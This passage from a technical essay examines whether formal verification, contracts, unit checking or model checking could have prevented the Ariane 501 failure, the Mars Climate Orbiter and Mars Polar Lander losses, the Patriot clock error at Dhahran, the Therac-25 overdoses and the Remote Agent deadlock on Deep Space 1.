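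His conclusion holds for proofs against the SRI's specification. But a proof that no run-time error can occur must meet a requirement that S did not include, and it cannot succeed until somebody supplies a limit on BH.

### Le Lann's case for system engineering

Le Lann returned to the question in his note on what he called "Ariane 4.5", which traces the accident to a single fault, the failure to capture the fact that Ariane 5 did not need alignment after lift-off. Only an engineer who knew the new launcher's technology could have known this. The fact holds whether the alignment function is hardware or software, new or reused, correct or full of errors.

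Verifying the alignment function would therefore have corrected a task that should not have been running and that flights 502 and 503 later did without. He invented the name Ariane 4.5 for an imaginary launcher that has Ariane 5's technology but still needs alignment in flight. In his view, everyone who debated how to correct the function was discussing that launcher, which nobody ever meant to build.

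His 1996 paper supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose engineers had built the conversion of BH into a chip, with the same 16-bit result. The flight would have failed in the same way, and the Board would presumably have blamed a hardware design error. Le Lann considers both the hardware and software labels meaningless, since the procedure ran correctly but had too little room for its result. He also distinguishes variables that are private to a program from those that depend on the outside world. Programmers can determine the range of a private variable, but the range of BH depends on the launcher's horizontal velocity.

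Le Lann still favoured proof, but he wanted engineers to do it earlier. In his method, proof-based system engineering, they first translate the client's needs and the environment into a precisely stated problem. They then prove that the design solves it, and finally that the chosen sizes and numbers are sufficient for the values the client has given, all before anyone writes code. An old design can be reused without a new proof if the problem it solved was at least as strong as the new one. Ariane 4's problem, with its slower build-up of horizontal velocity, was weaker than Ariane 5's, so the check would have failed.

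Le Lann claims that this method would have prevented the accident by forcing someone to ask a flight engineer for the ranges of horizontal velocity and BH on Ariane 5. But he writes that such methods had emerged only recently, so the project may not have had a usable one in time. The method also depends on people listing every relevant variable and describing it correctly. Le Lann describes BH as a value that goes to the on-board computer and determines the nozzle commands, whereas the Board found that the alignment function served no purpose after lift-off. If the Board is right, even an expert who knew how the flight had ended got a fact about BH wrong.

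His claim of a single root cause is also doubtful. He argues that no other factor precedes the requirements fault in the causal graph. But the engineers left BH unprotected while designing software for an SRI that Ariane 4 also used, and this decision does not seem to have resulted from a mistake about what Ariane 5 needed.

### How often are requirements to blame?

Leveson writes that almost all software-related accidents, in aerospace and elsewhere, have involved flawed requirements or misunderstandings about what the software should do. The software did what its designers intended, but that behaviour was unsafe for the system as a whole.

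Her evidence includes five spacecraft losses she studied, among them flight 501, but some fit her claim better than others. In 1999, for example, a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because an engineer had entered a wrong constant into a software file, which looks more like a slip than a flawed requirement.

Leveson's numerical evidence comes from Lutz, who examined 387 software errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors most often came from differences between the documented requirements and what the system needed, or from misunderstandings about the software's interface with the rest of the system. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran both missions, so this may be the study behind the figure of over 90% that Ladkin called folklore, though Leveson gives no such percentage. By the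 time of system testing, programmers have usually removed many simple coding mistakes, so requirements errors would make up a large share of what remains. The study is therefore weak evidence about software errors in general, but good evidence about the errors that survive checks on individual components.

Some advocates of proof accept much of this. *AutoReq* (2017), which proposes applying program-proving tools to requirements, lists flight 501 among disasters that arose from requirements problems. It also cites an aerospace project in which 49% of the requirements errors were due to incorrect facts about the problem world. A tool can detect requirements that contradict each other, but a wrong fact may not contradict anything. For example, documents that describe the SRI on Ariane 4's trajectory are consistent with each other but wrong for Ariane 5. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering*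 (2025), a research survey, treats validating requirements as highly dependent on domain knowledge.

The blame also depends on whom one asks. Nuseibeh collected the interpretations of the Board's report that he had heard from people in different specialities:

| Speciality | What went wrong | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | An incorrectly handled exception in a number conversion | Better programming practice |
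| Designers | Exception handling meant only for random hardware failures | A design in which software exceptions cannot halt working units |
| Requirements engineers | Alignment code that met no Ariane 5 requirement after lift-off | Better analysis and tracing of requirements |
| Test engineers | No test with Ariane 5's flight sequence and trajectory | More ground tests and reviews |
| Project managers | Ineffective reviews without outsiders | Closer cooperation with clear authority |

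Nuseibeh considers all five claims valid. As with the "but for" test, each group, including requirements engineers, has picked a factor from its own field. He reports his colleague Jeff Kramer's remark that the claims came from researchers because practitioners were much less enthusiastic about accepting blame. Nuseibeh also thought it typically infeasible to formally verify a whole software system such as Ariane's, a separate objection from the one about requirements.

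### Which missing facts can an analysis ask for?

Le Lann divided the participants in the debate into three camps. The first thought that inspecting the software would have prevented the accident. The second, which seemed to him the largest, blamed a requirements fault but thought that a good software engineering method would have avoided it. He belonged to the third, which relied on good system engineering. His answer to the second camp was "Maybe, with luck", because a software method could have led somebody to ask useful questions. He gave four examples:

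1. Under which conditions should this function be available, and when should something inhibit it?
2. What is the range of possible values for horizontal velocity?
3. What failure model do the designers assume for the processors?
4. Can something violate the assumption that the SRIs have no common failure?

He thought a software method much less likely to raise the last two questions. He also saw no reason to leave the first two to chance, since Ariane 5's engineers knew the answers and, with a good system engineering method, would have passed them on routinely. But the real project shows that relying on engineers to pass on what they know is also a gamble. Several partners agreed to leave the trajectory out of the SRI's specification, even though some of them, or people close to them, must have had access to it.

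Finding a missing range assumption with an overflow analyser does not depend on luck, because a program reads a finite number of inputs and the analyser needs a range for each. If nobody supplies one, the analyser raises an alarm, as in the toy program. *Analogue-digital systems and the modular decomposition of physical behaviour* concludes that verification could have found the problem "only if" the specification included the new range of values. This is true of an analysis that takes its ranges from the specification, but too strong for one that leaves them open.

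Newer tools can infer the missing assumption. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) describes one called EPIcuRus, which looks for conditions on a component's inputs under which the component meets its requirement. It combines a model checker with genetic programming, a search method that repeatedly varies and recombines candidate formulas.

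One of the test cases was software that controls a satellite's orientation through its reaction wheels. The design documents suggested that the requirements would hold for all possible input signals, but the researchers found that one did not. They could not prove its opposite either, so the software met the requirement for some inputs and violated it for others. The requirement therefore depended on an assumption that the documents did not mention, and the tool is designed to make such assumptions explicit. Applied to the SRI, a tool of this kind should produce a limit on BH or on the measurements used to calculate it, but it could not determine whether Ariane 5 stays within that limit.

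Checking when a function should run is harder but possible. *Analogue-digital systems* suggests dividing a flight into modes and requiring that the software for one mode cannot intervene in another. One can state this property in a specification and, in principle, verify it. On the SRI, a function that served only launch preparation could stop the processor that calculated the rocket's attitude and velocity in flight, so a check of this property would have found the violation even without trajectory data.

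Somebody would first have had to ask for the property, though, and the system specification required the opposite, a shutdown after any exception. Ariane 4's designers had also deliberately extended alignment into the flight. The check would have shown that alignment could stop the SRI in flight, but an Ariane 5 engineer would still have had to decide that the rocket did not need alignment after liftoff.

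### Checking an old contract against a new rocket

An assumption is easier to check if it travels with the component. This is the purpose of an assume-guarantee contract, which states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if the assumption holds. Design by contract applies the same idea to single routines. For a component M in an environment E, the composition rule follows the same pattern as the one for two programs in sequence:

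E guarantees A′, A′ ⇒ A, and M guarantees G whenever A holds; together these give: E and M guarantee G

The analysts of M only have to prove that A leads to G. Whoever installs M in a new environment has to show that the environment's guarantee A′ implies A.

In the toy program, the conversion was safe as long as each of the 400 inputs v lay between 0 and about 81.9. Its contract could therefore have the assumption 0 ≤ v ≤ 81 and the guarantee that the conversion succeeds. On the Ariane 4 version, v lies between 0 and 30. This range is within 0 to 81, so the environment's guarantee implies the component's assumption, and the conversion succeeds. On the Ariane 5 version, v can reach 150. A value of 100 satisfies the environment's guarantee but violates the component's assumption, so the implication fails. An engineer can see this by comparing two lines of text, without reading the code or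 rerunning the proof.

Suppose the Ariane 4 team had been less careful and copied its own rocket's range, 0 ≤ v ≤ 30, into the contract. The comparison with 150 would still have failed, because a contract presents the range to the next user as a condition to meet. If the same range had been entered in an analyser's settings, the tool would have assumed it was true and raised no alarm.

The copied range also rejects rockets on which the software would work. With v up to 60, the total is at most 24,000, which fits into 16 bits. A contract derived from the code is more useful for reuse than one derived from the first vehicle. Under either contract, rejection means only that the old proof does not cover the rocket, not that the rocket will fail.

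Real launchers complicate the rule because the SRI and the trajectory depend on each other. The SRI works only if the rocket keeps to a suitable path, and the rocket keeps to its path only if the SRI sends correct data. Two guarantees that simply assume each other prove nothing. The usual solution is to argue forward in time. At lift-off, BH is within its limits. If the SRI has sent correct data so far, the rocket is still on its planned path at the next moment. If the planned path keeps BH within its limits there, the SRI sends correct data again. On Ariane 4 this argument holds for all 40 seconds. On Ariane 5 it fails at the first moment when the planned path takes BH over the limit, which came while Flight 501 was still flying normally.

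### Two halves of a comparison

In the implication A′ ⇒ A, A′ is a statement about the rocket and A is a statement about the component. The Ariane 5 project had put neither into the SRI's documents, and the Board chaired by Lions asked for both. Its recommendation R10 covers A′, the trajectory data. A is covered by the "declaration of limitation", a statement of operating limits that the Board wanted for every mission-critical device.

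Writing down either the trajectory or the limit on BH might have been enough, if it had reached someone who knew the other. The supplier could have compared a trajectory in its specification with the limit, or the company responsible for the whole launcher could have compared a declared limit with the trajectory. Declaring the limit would have taken less work, because the engineers had already identified BH as a variable that could overflow. R4 makes the comparison more likely, because it brings the launcher company, the "Industrial Architect", into the reviews that look at each item's restrictions on use.

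The wording of a declared limit matters. "BH must not exceed 32,767 units" would mean little to a trajectory planner, because BH is a quantity inside the SRI. Zave and Jackson ask engineers to give each basic term a designation, an informal description of what it refers to in the environment. Here, the restriction should be about horizontal velocity during the first 40 seconds of flight. Somebody who understands the alignment calculation has to translate the limit on BH into a limit on velocity, and a mistake there would make the comparison worthless even though both documents exist.

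### Assumptions that leave no trace in the code

The limit on BH was easy to recover because the code has an operation that fails when BH exceeds it. Other assumptions behind the SRI had no such operation. For example, the alignment function assumed that the launcher was standing still. This was false for about 40 seconds on every Ariane 4 flight with this type of SRI, and no operation failed. A run-time error analysis would not have found this assumption, because nothing in the arithmetic shows that the numbers are supposed to describe a stationary rocket.

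The failure assumption is similar. The program in one SRI need not mention the other SRI, so analysing that program alone cannot reveal that a second unit runs the same program on measurements of the same flight. Engineers can model both units, as in the four-state example, but they have to think of the common fault themselves. Le Lann's last two questions concern this point.

*Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016) names such cases after the computer scientist Horning, who saw the neglected danger as "that the environment will do something the designer never anticipated." Its example, flight 501, fits only partly. The relevant assumption dated from the design for Ariane 4, when the software had a reference environment with well-defined ranges for several trajectory parameters. The paper reports that losing this information made it harder to see that the software did not suit Ariane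 5. So somebody had anticipated the problem at least in part, and an analysis could have recovered the limit from the code.

Jackson gives a reason why no method can complete W. A computer's makers ensure that it behaves as its manual describes, but the environment is usually a piece of the physical world, and any general statement about it may have an unlimited number of exceptions and special cases. A team can go through a program's inputs systematically because their number is limited, but it has no similar list of facts about the world.

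*Analogue-digital systems* accepts that verification becomes harder with each factor or component failure included, and is probably impossible for a complex system. It still prefers including them to verifying an incomplete system, partly because explicit assumptions let engineers estimate the chance of failure. For flight 501, they could have written down the assumption that at most one SRI stops and estimated the probability that it was false. To justify a very small estimate, they would have had to explain why two identical programs should fail independently.

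## Does the claim fare better for other classic accidents?

The SRI's documents for flight 501 omitted critical information. Three years later, NASA lost a spacecraft whose documents included the critical information but whose software did not comply with them. The argument for verification should be stronger in such a case, because a proof checks a program against its specification.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

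NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter on 11 December 1998 to study Martian weather and relay signals from a lander that would follow. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed and navigated the mission, and Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the spacecraft. The orbiter had reaction wheels, flywheels that absorbed the turning effect of sunlight on its solar panel. Small thrusters fired from time to time so that the wheels could slow down, and each firing slightly changed the orbiter's path. A ground program called SM_FORCES calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file for the navigators.

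According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface specification required the impulse in newton-seconds, but SM_FORCES supplied it in pound-force seconds. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so a hypothetical firing of 44.5 newton-seconds would have appeared in the file as 10, and the navigators would have underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.45. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, because the solar panel made the orbiter asymmetrical. The orbiter should have passed Mars at a height of 226 kilometres on 23 September 1999, but corrected calculations later gave a height of 57 kilometres, below the 80 kilometres considered the minimum survivable.

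An overflow analyser would have reported nothing, since 10 and 44.5 are both ordinary numbers. The error was a mismatch of units. A unit checker can detect this if programmers label each quantity with its unit, because it then does algebra on the labels alongside the arithmetic. It has to track units and not just physical dimensions, since newton-seconds and pound-force seconds are both force multiplied by time, and a check of dimensions alone would have missed the mismatch.

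Leveson reports the developers' account of how the error arose. They reused software from an earlier orbiter, Mars Global Surveyor, but replaced its thruster equation because the new thrusters had a different size. The manufacturer supplied its equations in English units. The earlier team had included the factor 4.45 without an obvious comment, and the new team didn't recognise it. In a simplified form, with units in brackets, the old line was

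impulse [N·s] = 4.45 [N/lbf] × thrust [lbf] × time [s]

and the new line was

impulse [lbf·s] = thrust [lbf] × time [s]

If the file is declared to require newton-seconds, a checker accepts the old line and rejects the new one. The labels would also have shown the new team what the 4.45 was for.

Such a check has to cover the programs on both sides of the file. SM_FORCES could calculate consistently in pounds and the navigation software consistently in newtons, and each would pass a unit check on its own. Someone has to take the unit of each file entry from the interface specification and give it to the checker for both programs.

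Somebody also has to label the thruster data correctly. The acceptance testers compared the program's output with a hand calculation that contained the same error. If the programmers had believed the manufacturer's figures were in newtons, the checker would have accepted the program. But programmers who have to write a label must at least ask which unit the manufacturer used, and they could have looked that up.

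The sources disagree about whether the specification stated the units. Leveson cites an article by the journalist James Oberg, who claimed that JPL never specified them. If so, the case would resemble Ariane's, because there would have been no written requirement to check the output against. NASA's investigators and the developers both say that the specification required metric units. The developers' account deserves particular weight because a missing specification would have excused them.

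### Would the project have checked the units?

A unit check could therefore have found the fault, but the project might not have run one, and was even less likely to have attempted a formal proof. According to the investigators, the developers and testers did not properly use the interface specification, and nobody appeared to have tested the ground software from end to end. They also found that the team had too little training to recognise that this software was critical to the mission. A later NASA safety message (NASA, 2009) attributes the loss to a verification process that did not confirm that the software met its requirements.

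Advocates can answer that a unit check built into the programming language needs no separate project, because the compiler applies it to every program, including those nobody considers critical. Ada compilers could do a basic version of this in the 1980s. A programmer could declare newton-seconds and pound-force seconds as different types, and the compiler would refuse to mix them. This is a good argument, but the check still relies on programmers to declare the types and connect them to the file.

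The navigators saw signs of this fault during the mission. Errors in the file format kept them from using the data for the first four months. Within a week of starting to use it in April 1999, they saw that it underestimated the effect of the firings. The discrepancy looked small because they could measure the orbiter's speed only along the line of sight from Earth, and most of the thrust pointed across that line. They discussed it by email instead of using JPL's formal procedure for reporting anomalies.

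A correct figure was also available, because the orbiter's onboard software used metric units and the orbiter sent its own velocity calculations to Earth. The navigators did not learn of these data until long after launch. NASA thought that comparing them with the tracking data early on might have revealed the problem.

About an hour before the orbiter was due to enter orbit, new tracking data lowered the estimated height to as little as 110 kilometres. This warning was correct but had little effect at that point. The team had a plan for an extra manoeuvre that could have raised the path, and discussed it, but did not carry it out, partly because nobody had finished preparing and testing the procedure.

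A unit checker's warning before launch would have named one line of code and two units, so it would have been easier to act on than the navigators' small unexplained error, which had many possible causes. The investigators later recommended a similar check for the lander still on its way to Mars. They wanted the project to verify its use of units and to audit all data passing between JPL and Lockheed Martin against the interface specifications.

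### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. It sent no data during its descent, so the cause is not certain. JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, a review board report, concludes that the descent engines probably shut down too early because the software mistook a false signal from a landing leg for touchdown.

Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that switched on when the leg touched the ground. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two consecutive "on" readings as touchdown. The engines had to stop quickly after touchdown, or the lander might tip over. But a sensor could also switch on briefly when the legs unfolded, about a minute before the lander came within 40 metres of the ground.

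The software began reading the sensors long before the lander needed them, to keep the load on the processor constant. It could act on the readings only once the radar detected a height of 40 metres. At that moment it checked whether each sensor was wrongly showing touchdown, and if so it ignored that sensor from then on. The false signal had ended by then, so the sensor passed, but the program had stored the earlier touchdown signal in a variable and never reset it.

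A shortened sequence for one leg shows the fault:

| Reading | Sensor | Stored touchdown | May the software act? | Engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | No | No | Running |
| 2 | On | Yes | No | Running |
| 3 | Off | Yes | No | Running |
| Height of 40 metres | Off, so it passes the check | Yes | Yes | Running |
| 4 | Off | Yes | Yes | Stopped |

On the real flight, thousands of readings would have come between the false signal and the 40-metre mark. With the engines off, the lander would have fallen the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 20 metres per second instead of the planned 2.5. One line of code that resets the stored value prevents this, and the team for the lander planned for 2001 added it.

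In tests, the false signals lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds on average. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covers two readings, and one shorter than 10 never does. Between those lengths, the result depends on when the signal starts. If it is equally likely to start at any point between readings, a 12-millisecond signal has a 20% chance of covering two readings, and a 16-millisecond signal has a 60% chance. JPL tested the 2001 lander's legs twice under Martian conditions. The longest signal was 26.5 milliseconds in one test and 25 in the other, so either would have caused a crash in a real landing.

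### The requirement that disappeared

The system requirements prohibited this by stating that the software must not begin to use the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure the project later changed to 40. When engineers transferred the touchdown requirements to the software requirements specification, they left out only this one, so the programmers didn't have it and nobody tested for it.

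On 16 June 1997 a test of the legs recorded the false signals. Two weeks later engineers reviewed the touchdown code line by line, without the engineer responsible for the sensors, and did not consider those signals. On 4 June 1998 the team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but the sensors were wired incorrectly because of an error in a drawing. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but they did not unfold the legs again.

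The fault was a good target for a model checker. The relevant state for each leg is four yes-or-no values: the last reading, the current reading, the stored touchdown and the sensor's health. With one more value for whether the software may act, three legs give at most 2¹³, or 8,192, states. The modeller could let every sensor switch on or off at any time, without knowing anything about unfolding legs. The property to check would be that the engines stop only if one sensor has shown touchdown twice in a row below 40 metres. The checker would find the sequence in the table almost immediately.

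This is an advantage over the tests that the project ran. The testers simulated a sensor that was permanently on, and the software correctly ignored it, which gave the engineers some confidence in the program. The testers did not simulate a sensor that switched on and off again, a case that a checker would have explored along with all the others. The incorrect wiring would not have affected a model either. Unlike on Ariane, a proof would have offered a way to find the error that did not depend on the tests.

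But the property comes from the rule the engineers had left out. The software specification required the program to generate a landing event after two consecutive touchdown readings from any "good" sensor. The faulty program met this requirement as literally written. It had two consecutive readings from a sensor it had marked as good, but the readings were a minute old. A verifier who checked only this requirement might have proved the program correct.

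A strict version of the property would also have raised a question about the corrected program. If a sensor switched on at the last reading before the 40-metre mark and stayed on for the next, the program JPL described would still stop the engines, although one of the two readings came too early. This was very unlikely because the legs had unfolded about a minute before, but engineers would still have had to decide whether to accept the case, and discussing it might have led them to the purpose of the rule.

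### A test of the lander's software after the loss

The claim about Mars Polar Lander, unlike most claims about classic accidents, has been tried in practice. In *Mars Polar Lander fault identification using model-based testing*, Blackburn, Busser and colleagues (2001) applied their Test Automation Framework to the touchdown software. The framework generates test inputs and expected results from a model of the requirements, then runs the tests on the program. Like formal verification, this requires translating the requirements into a precise model, but it does not prove that the program behaves correctly in every case.

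Blackburn, Busser and Nauman (2002) describe the work in more detail in *Interface-Driven Model-Based Test Automation*. They wrote the English requirements as seven linked tables, one of which recorded which leg had first sent a false signal. To keep the number of tests small, they assumed that only one leg at a time would do so. They ran the generated tests on the real touchdown code and found the error in less than 24 hours.

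The modellers used the software requirements, including the sentence about two consecutive readings, and the two requirements they quote do not include the missing rule. They evidently took the text to mean that an early false signal should not count later, as any sensible engineer would. This weakens the objection that verification was bound to fail without the missing rule. Turning an ambiguous sentence into a table forces the modeller to choose a meaning, and that choice can reveal that a program satisfies only the literal wording.

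According to the paper, the team modelled the requirements "without knowing anything about the actual cause" and deliberately avoided looking at the code first. This makes the trial more convincing than an analysis by someone who already knows the faulty line. But hindsight still narrowed the search, because the team worked after the loss and on the touchdown monitor, one small component of a spacecraft in which JPL identified four potentially serious weaknesses in the propulsion and thermal design alone. The 24 hours therefore cover only the search for a fault in the right component and don't show how long it would have taken to check the whole lander.

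There are other reasons for caution. Two of the paper's authors had invented the test-generation tool in the framework. The paper states that the software marked the leg's sensor as bad and then failed to ignore it, while JPL found that the sensor passed its health check. It also dates the launch to February 1994, almost five years too early. None of this changes the main result that tests generated from the written requirements failed on the real code.

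The method was available in time, since Blackburn and colleagues had been using it since 1996. It is less certain that the project would have used it. Before the landing, a group of senior JPL specialists had drawn up a fault tree, a diagram of the ways the descent could fail, which included a premature touchdown signal. Lockheed Martin described the software's design and testing to them, and they were left with no concerns. They had asked about the right component and the right failure, but they lacked a method that examined the code instead of a description of it. On this evidence, the claim that verification would have helped is stronger for the lander than for Ariane, though a project that leaves out a requirement may also leave out the property that verification would check.

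Engineers eventually found the fault by accident, during a test of the 2001 lander. Someone pressed the touchdown simulation button too early, noticed the mistake and released it. The engines later shut down too soon, and the team investigated.

### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. In 1992 the US General Accounting Office, which investigated for Congress, traced the failure to a rounding error in the battery's clock.

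The computer counted tenths of a second since it was switched on, then multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits (0.000110011…), as one third does in decimal. The computer kept 23 binary places and dropped the rest. The stored number was therefore 838,860/8,388,608, which is too small by

0.8 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.000000095

Each tick of the clock added this error, in seconds. After 100 hours, or 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3.6 million ticks, the clock was about 0.34 seconds behind. A missile flying at 2,000 metres per second covers almost 690 metres in that time. The radar searched for a missile only in a limited region around its predicted position, so by then it was searching the wrong region.

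The clock error grows linearly with running time, so it is easy to prove that the error stays within a tolerance of T seconds, given an assumption about how long the system runs. The system is safe for about T/0.000000095 ticks. For example, a hypothetical tolerance of 0.05 seconds allows about 524,000 ticks, or 14.6 hours.

This assumption was wrong in the same way as the one about Ariane's trajectory. The Patriot's designers meant it to move often, so that an enemy could not locate it, and to run for only a few hours in one place, but the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. After 8 hours the clock error is about 0.027 seconds, and a verifier that assumed an 8-hour run might well have proved the clock accurate enough. The Patriot's targets had also changed. Its designers expected aircraft, and an aircraft at 600 metres per second moves only about 16 metres in 0.027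 seconds.

The numerical analyst Robert Skeel pointed out in 1992 that it also matters which property is proved. The radar needed the difference between two times. If the program calculates both with the same inexact 0.1, most of the error cancels, leaving only about a millionth of a second for times one second apart. But programmers had introduced a more accurate conversion in only some parts of the program. When the program subtracted a time calculated one way from a time calculated the other way, the whole 0.34 seconds remained. A proof that each conversion was accurate enough for a single tick would have missed this, because the fault lay in combining the two conversions.

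Israeli users had noticed the drift after about 8 hours and reported it to the Army on 11 February. The Patriot project office then told users that very long running times could cause a problem, without saying how long. Army officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to cause one. A proof could have helped here by supplying the number of hours, much as a figure for BH would have been more useful than "a large margin of safety". Restarting the computer from time to time would have kept the error small. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack.

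### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, and several of them died. It could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target that a turntable moved into place. The strong beam was deadly if the target was missing.

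In two accidents at Tyler, Texas, in 1986, the operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and corrected it to "e" for electrons. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it could miss a correction made during that time. One part of the program then prepared an X-ray treatment and another an electron treatment. This is a race condition, an error that depends on which of two activities happens first. Operators who corrected the entry slowly never triggered it, so it was hard to reproduce.

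Model checkers are good at finding races because they try every order of events. A model needs little more than the operator's entry, the beam setting and the position of the turntable. The property to check is that the strong beam is never on without the target in place. It holds if the operator edits the entry before the software begins setting the magnets, but fails if the edit comes while it is setting them. The model needs no unusual fact about the world, since everybody knew that operators correct typing errors.

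However, the manufacturer's safety analysis had left out software errors. Earlier machines in the series had hardware interlocks, independent devices that prevented the beam from switching on in a dangerous configuration. The Therac-20 had the same editing fault, but there the fault blew fuses instead of injuring patients. The Therac-25's designers removed the interlocks and relied on the software. As with BH, people took a component's harmless record as evidence that it was correct, when something outside the code had made it harmless. A model of the Therac-20 software would have satisfied the property with the interlocks included and violated it without them.

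The overdose at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. The program increased a one-byte variable each time it ran a set-up routine, and it could skip a check of the machine's position when the variable was zero. One byte holds only 256 values, so the variable returned to zero on every 256th pass. An analyser that reports integer overflow could have flagged that line, but it could not have shown why zero was dangerous.

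The main problem for the claim is timing. The manufacturer developed the software in assembly language in the 1970s and early 1980s. Researchers published the first work on model checking in 1981, and no practical tool could have analysed such a program before the first patient was injured. Engineers could have reasoned about the race condition by hand, but only if they had thought the software could be dangerous.

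Muffy Thomas, a computer scientist in Glasgow, later analysed the editing fault with formal methods. Leveson and Clark Turner had already published a detailed reconstruction of the accidents, so her proof concerned a known error. It is good evidence that formal notation can express the error, but it is weak evidence on whether an analyst in 1982 would have looked for the fault.

### Comparing the four cases

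The verdicts below use "could" and "would" in the same senses as for flight 501. They concern what a method would have needed, so a correct assumption recorded in the wrong document counts only partly.

| Accident | Fault | Property needed | Was the assumption on record? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Ground software wrote pound-force seconds | Each value in the file has the unit that the interface specification requires | Yes, in the interface specification | A unit check could have found it, and would have if somebody had applied it to ground software with correct labels |
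| Mars Polar Lander (probable cause) | Software kept an early false touchdown signal | Only readings from the last 40 metres can stop the engines | Partly: in the system requirements, but not in the software requirements | Model checking could have found it, and generated tests later did; whether the project would have used either is uncertain |
| Patriot at Dhahran | Clock error grew with running time | Clock error stays within tolerance for the whole period of operation | No: the designers expected a few hours of operation, not 100 | A proof could have given a limit in hours, but with the expected running time it might have confirmed the design |
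| Therac-25 at Tyler | Software missed a quick correction by the operator | The strong beam is never on without the target | No: the safety analysis left out software, and nobody had recorded that the old interlocks hid the fault | Model checking could find it today, but no practical tool existed in time |

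## Has the claim ever been put to a test?

All the verdicts on these four accidents come from people who knew that something had gone wrong. Even the tests that exposed the touchdown fault in Mars Polar Lander's software were done after the loss and started with the right component. To avoid hindsight, somebody has to verify software before it flies and then see what fails. NASA once did this with its Deep Space 1 spacecraft, though not as a planned test of the claim.

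### Remote Agent before the flight

NASA launched Deep Space 1 on 24 October 1998 to test new technology, including Remote Agent, a program from NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL that could run the spacecraft without step-by-step commands from Earth. Remote Agent's planner turned the mission's goals into a schedule of tasks, its Executive carried out the schedule, and a third part diagnosed failures and suggested ways to recover.

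The Executive ran many tasks at once, and two could conflict if, for example, one needed the camera on and the other needed it off. A task therefore had to lock a setting, such as "camera on", before relying on it. A background process called the daemon compared the table of locks with a database of the spacecraft's actual state. If a locked setting had changed unexpectedly, the daemon interrupted the tasks that depended on it.

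In April and May 1997, while Remote Agent was still in development, researchers at Ames examined this part with SPIN, a model checker for programs in which several processes run at the same time. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how they reduced about 3,000 lines of LISP code to a 500-line model. They kept the operations on the lock table, left out most other details and allowed only a few tasks and settings. They then checked two rules. A task must release all its locks before it ends, and if a locked setting fails, every task that relies on it must end.

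Modelling took about 12 person-weeks and checking took about one more week. SPIN explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the version of the model, and never took more than 20 seconds. The team found five errors. One broke the rule about releasing locks, three broke the rule about failed settings, and the fifth only made the program do some work twice. The Remote Agent programmers thought they would probably not have found these errors otherwise.

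One of the errors was in the daemon, which repeated three steps:

1. Check the lock table against the database.
2. Look at a counter to see whether anything has changed in the meantime.
3. If nothing has changed, sleep until the next event.

If a change occurs between steps 2 and 3, the daemon has already decided to sleep, so it misses the change. The researchers suggested putting both steps into a critical section, a stretch of code that the scheduler cannot interrupt.

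This is better evidence than any of the reconstructions, because nobody knew of a fault in the code when the work began. But the researchers simplified the program informally, without proving that the model kept all of the program's errors, so there may have been more than the five they found. Nobody can know whether any of those five would have caused trouble in space.

### The same error in flight

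Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999, at 11:04 Pacific time. About 20 hours later, controllers noticed that it had not carried out a command. The Executive was stuck, but the rest of the spacecraft was healthy.

Two processes had deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. Process A checked whether a signal from process B had arrived, waited for one if it hadn't, and then sent a signal back. B needed A's signal before it could send its next one. This time, B's signal arrived after A had checked but before A began to wait. A then waited for a signal that had already come, so it never sent the reply B was waiting for. This was the same error as the daemon's, in a different part of the Executive.

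The fault had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing. Suppose that it struck at random about once every 300 hours. The chance of meeting it in the first 20 hours of flight would then have been

1 − e^(−20/300) ≈ 0.06

or about 6%. Bad luck is therefore possible, but it is more likely that the flight differed from the tests in some way that mattered. Havelund and colleagues point out that the order in which processes run is very sensitive to the operating system and to whatever else is running. A model checker does not depend on these conditions.

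The researchers give two reasons why the 1997 study did not catch the fault. They had wanted to evaluate the method, not to validate Remote Agent, and had no resources for a full analysis. The programmers also wrote the faulty code after the study had ended. Of the six conditions for prevention, the one that failed was that the team must apply the method to the right component, which was impossible in 1997 because the faulty code did not exist yet. A project would have had to repeat the analysis whenever the code changed, and that would have been a lot of work, since one part of the Executive alone took 13 person-weeks.

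Formal verification may be getting less laborious. *Specula* (2026) describes a system that automatically writes models of existing programs and then checks them. The system found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 200 of them through model checking. Developers had confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs reported to them at the time of writing. Nobody knows how many of these would have caused a serious failure.

The Remote Agent team found the source of the deadlock by late Tuesday afternoon and wrote a correction, but the mission decided not to send it to the spacecraft because the team had not tested it enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur. On Friday Remote Agent ran for another six hours without the correction and achieved the remaining 30% of its objectives. The decision was sensible because controllers could switch Remote Agent off with a single command, so the stakes were low. It shows that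 engineers may have good reasons not to fix a confirmed fault even when they have a correction, though a warning during development would have been easier to act on.

### The clean-room weekend

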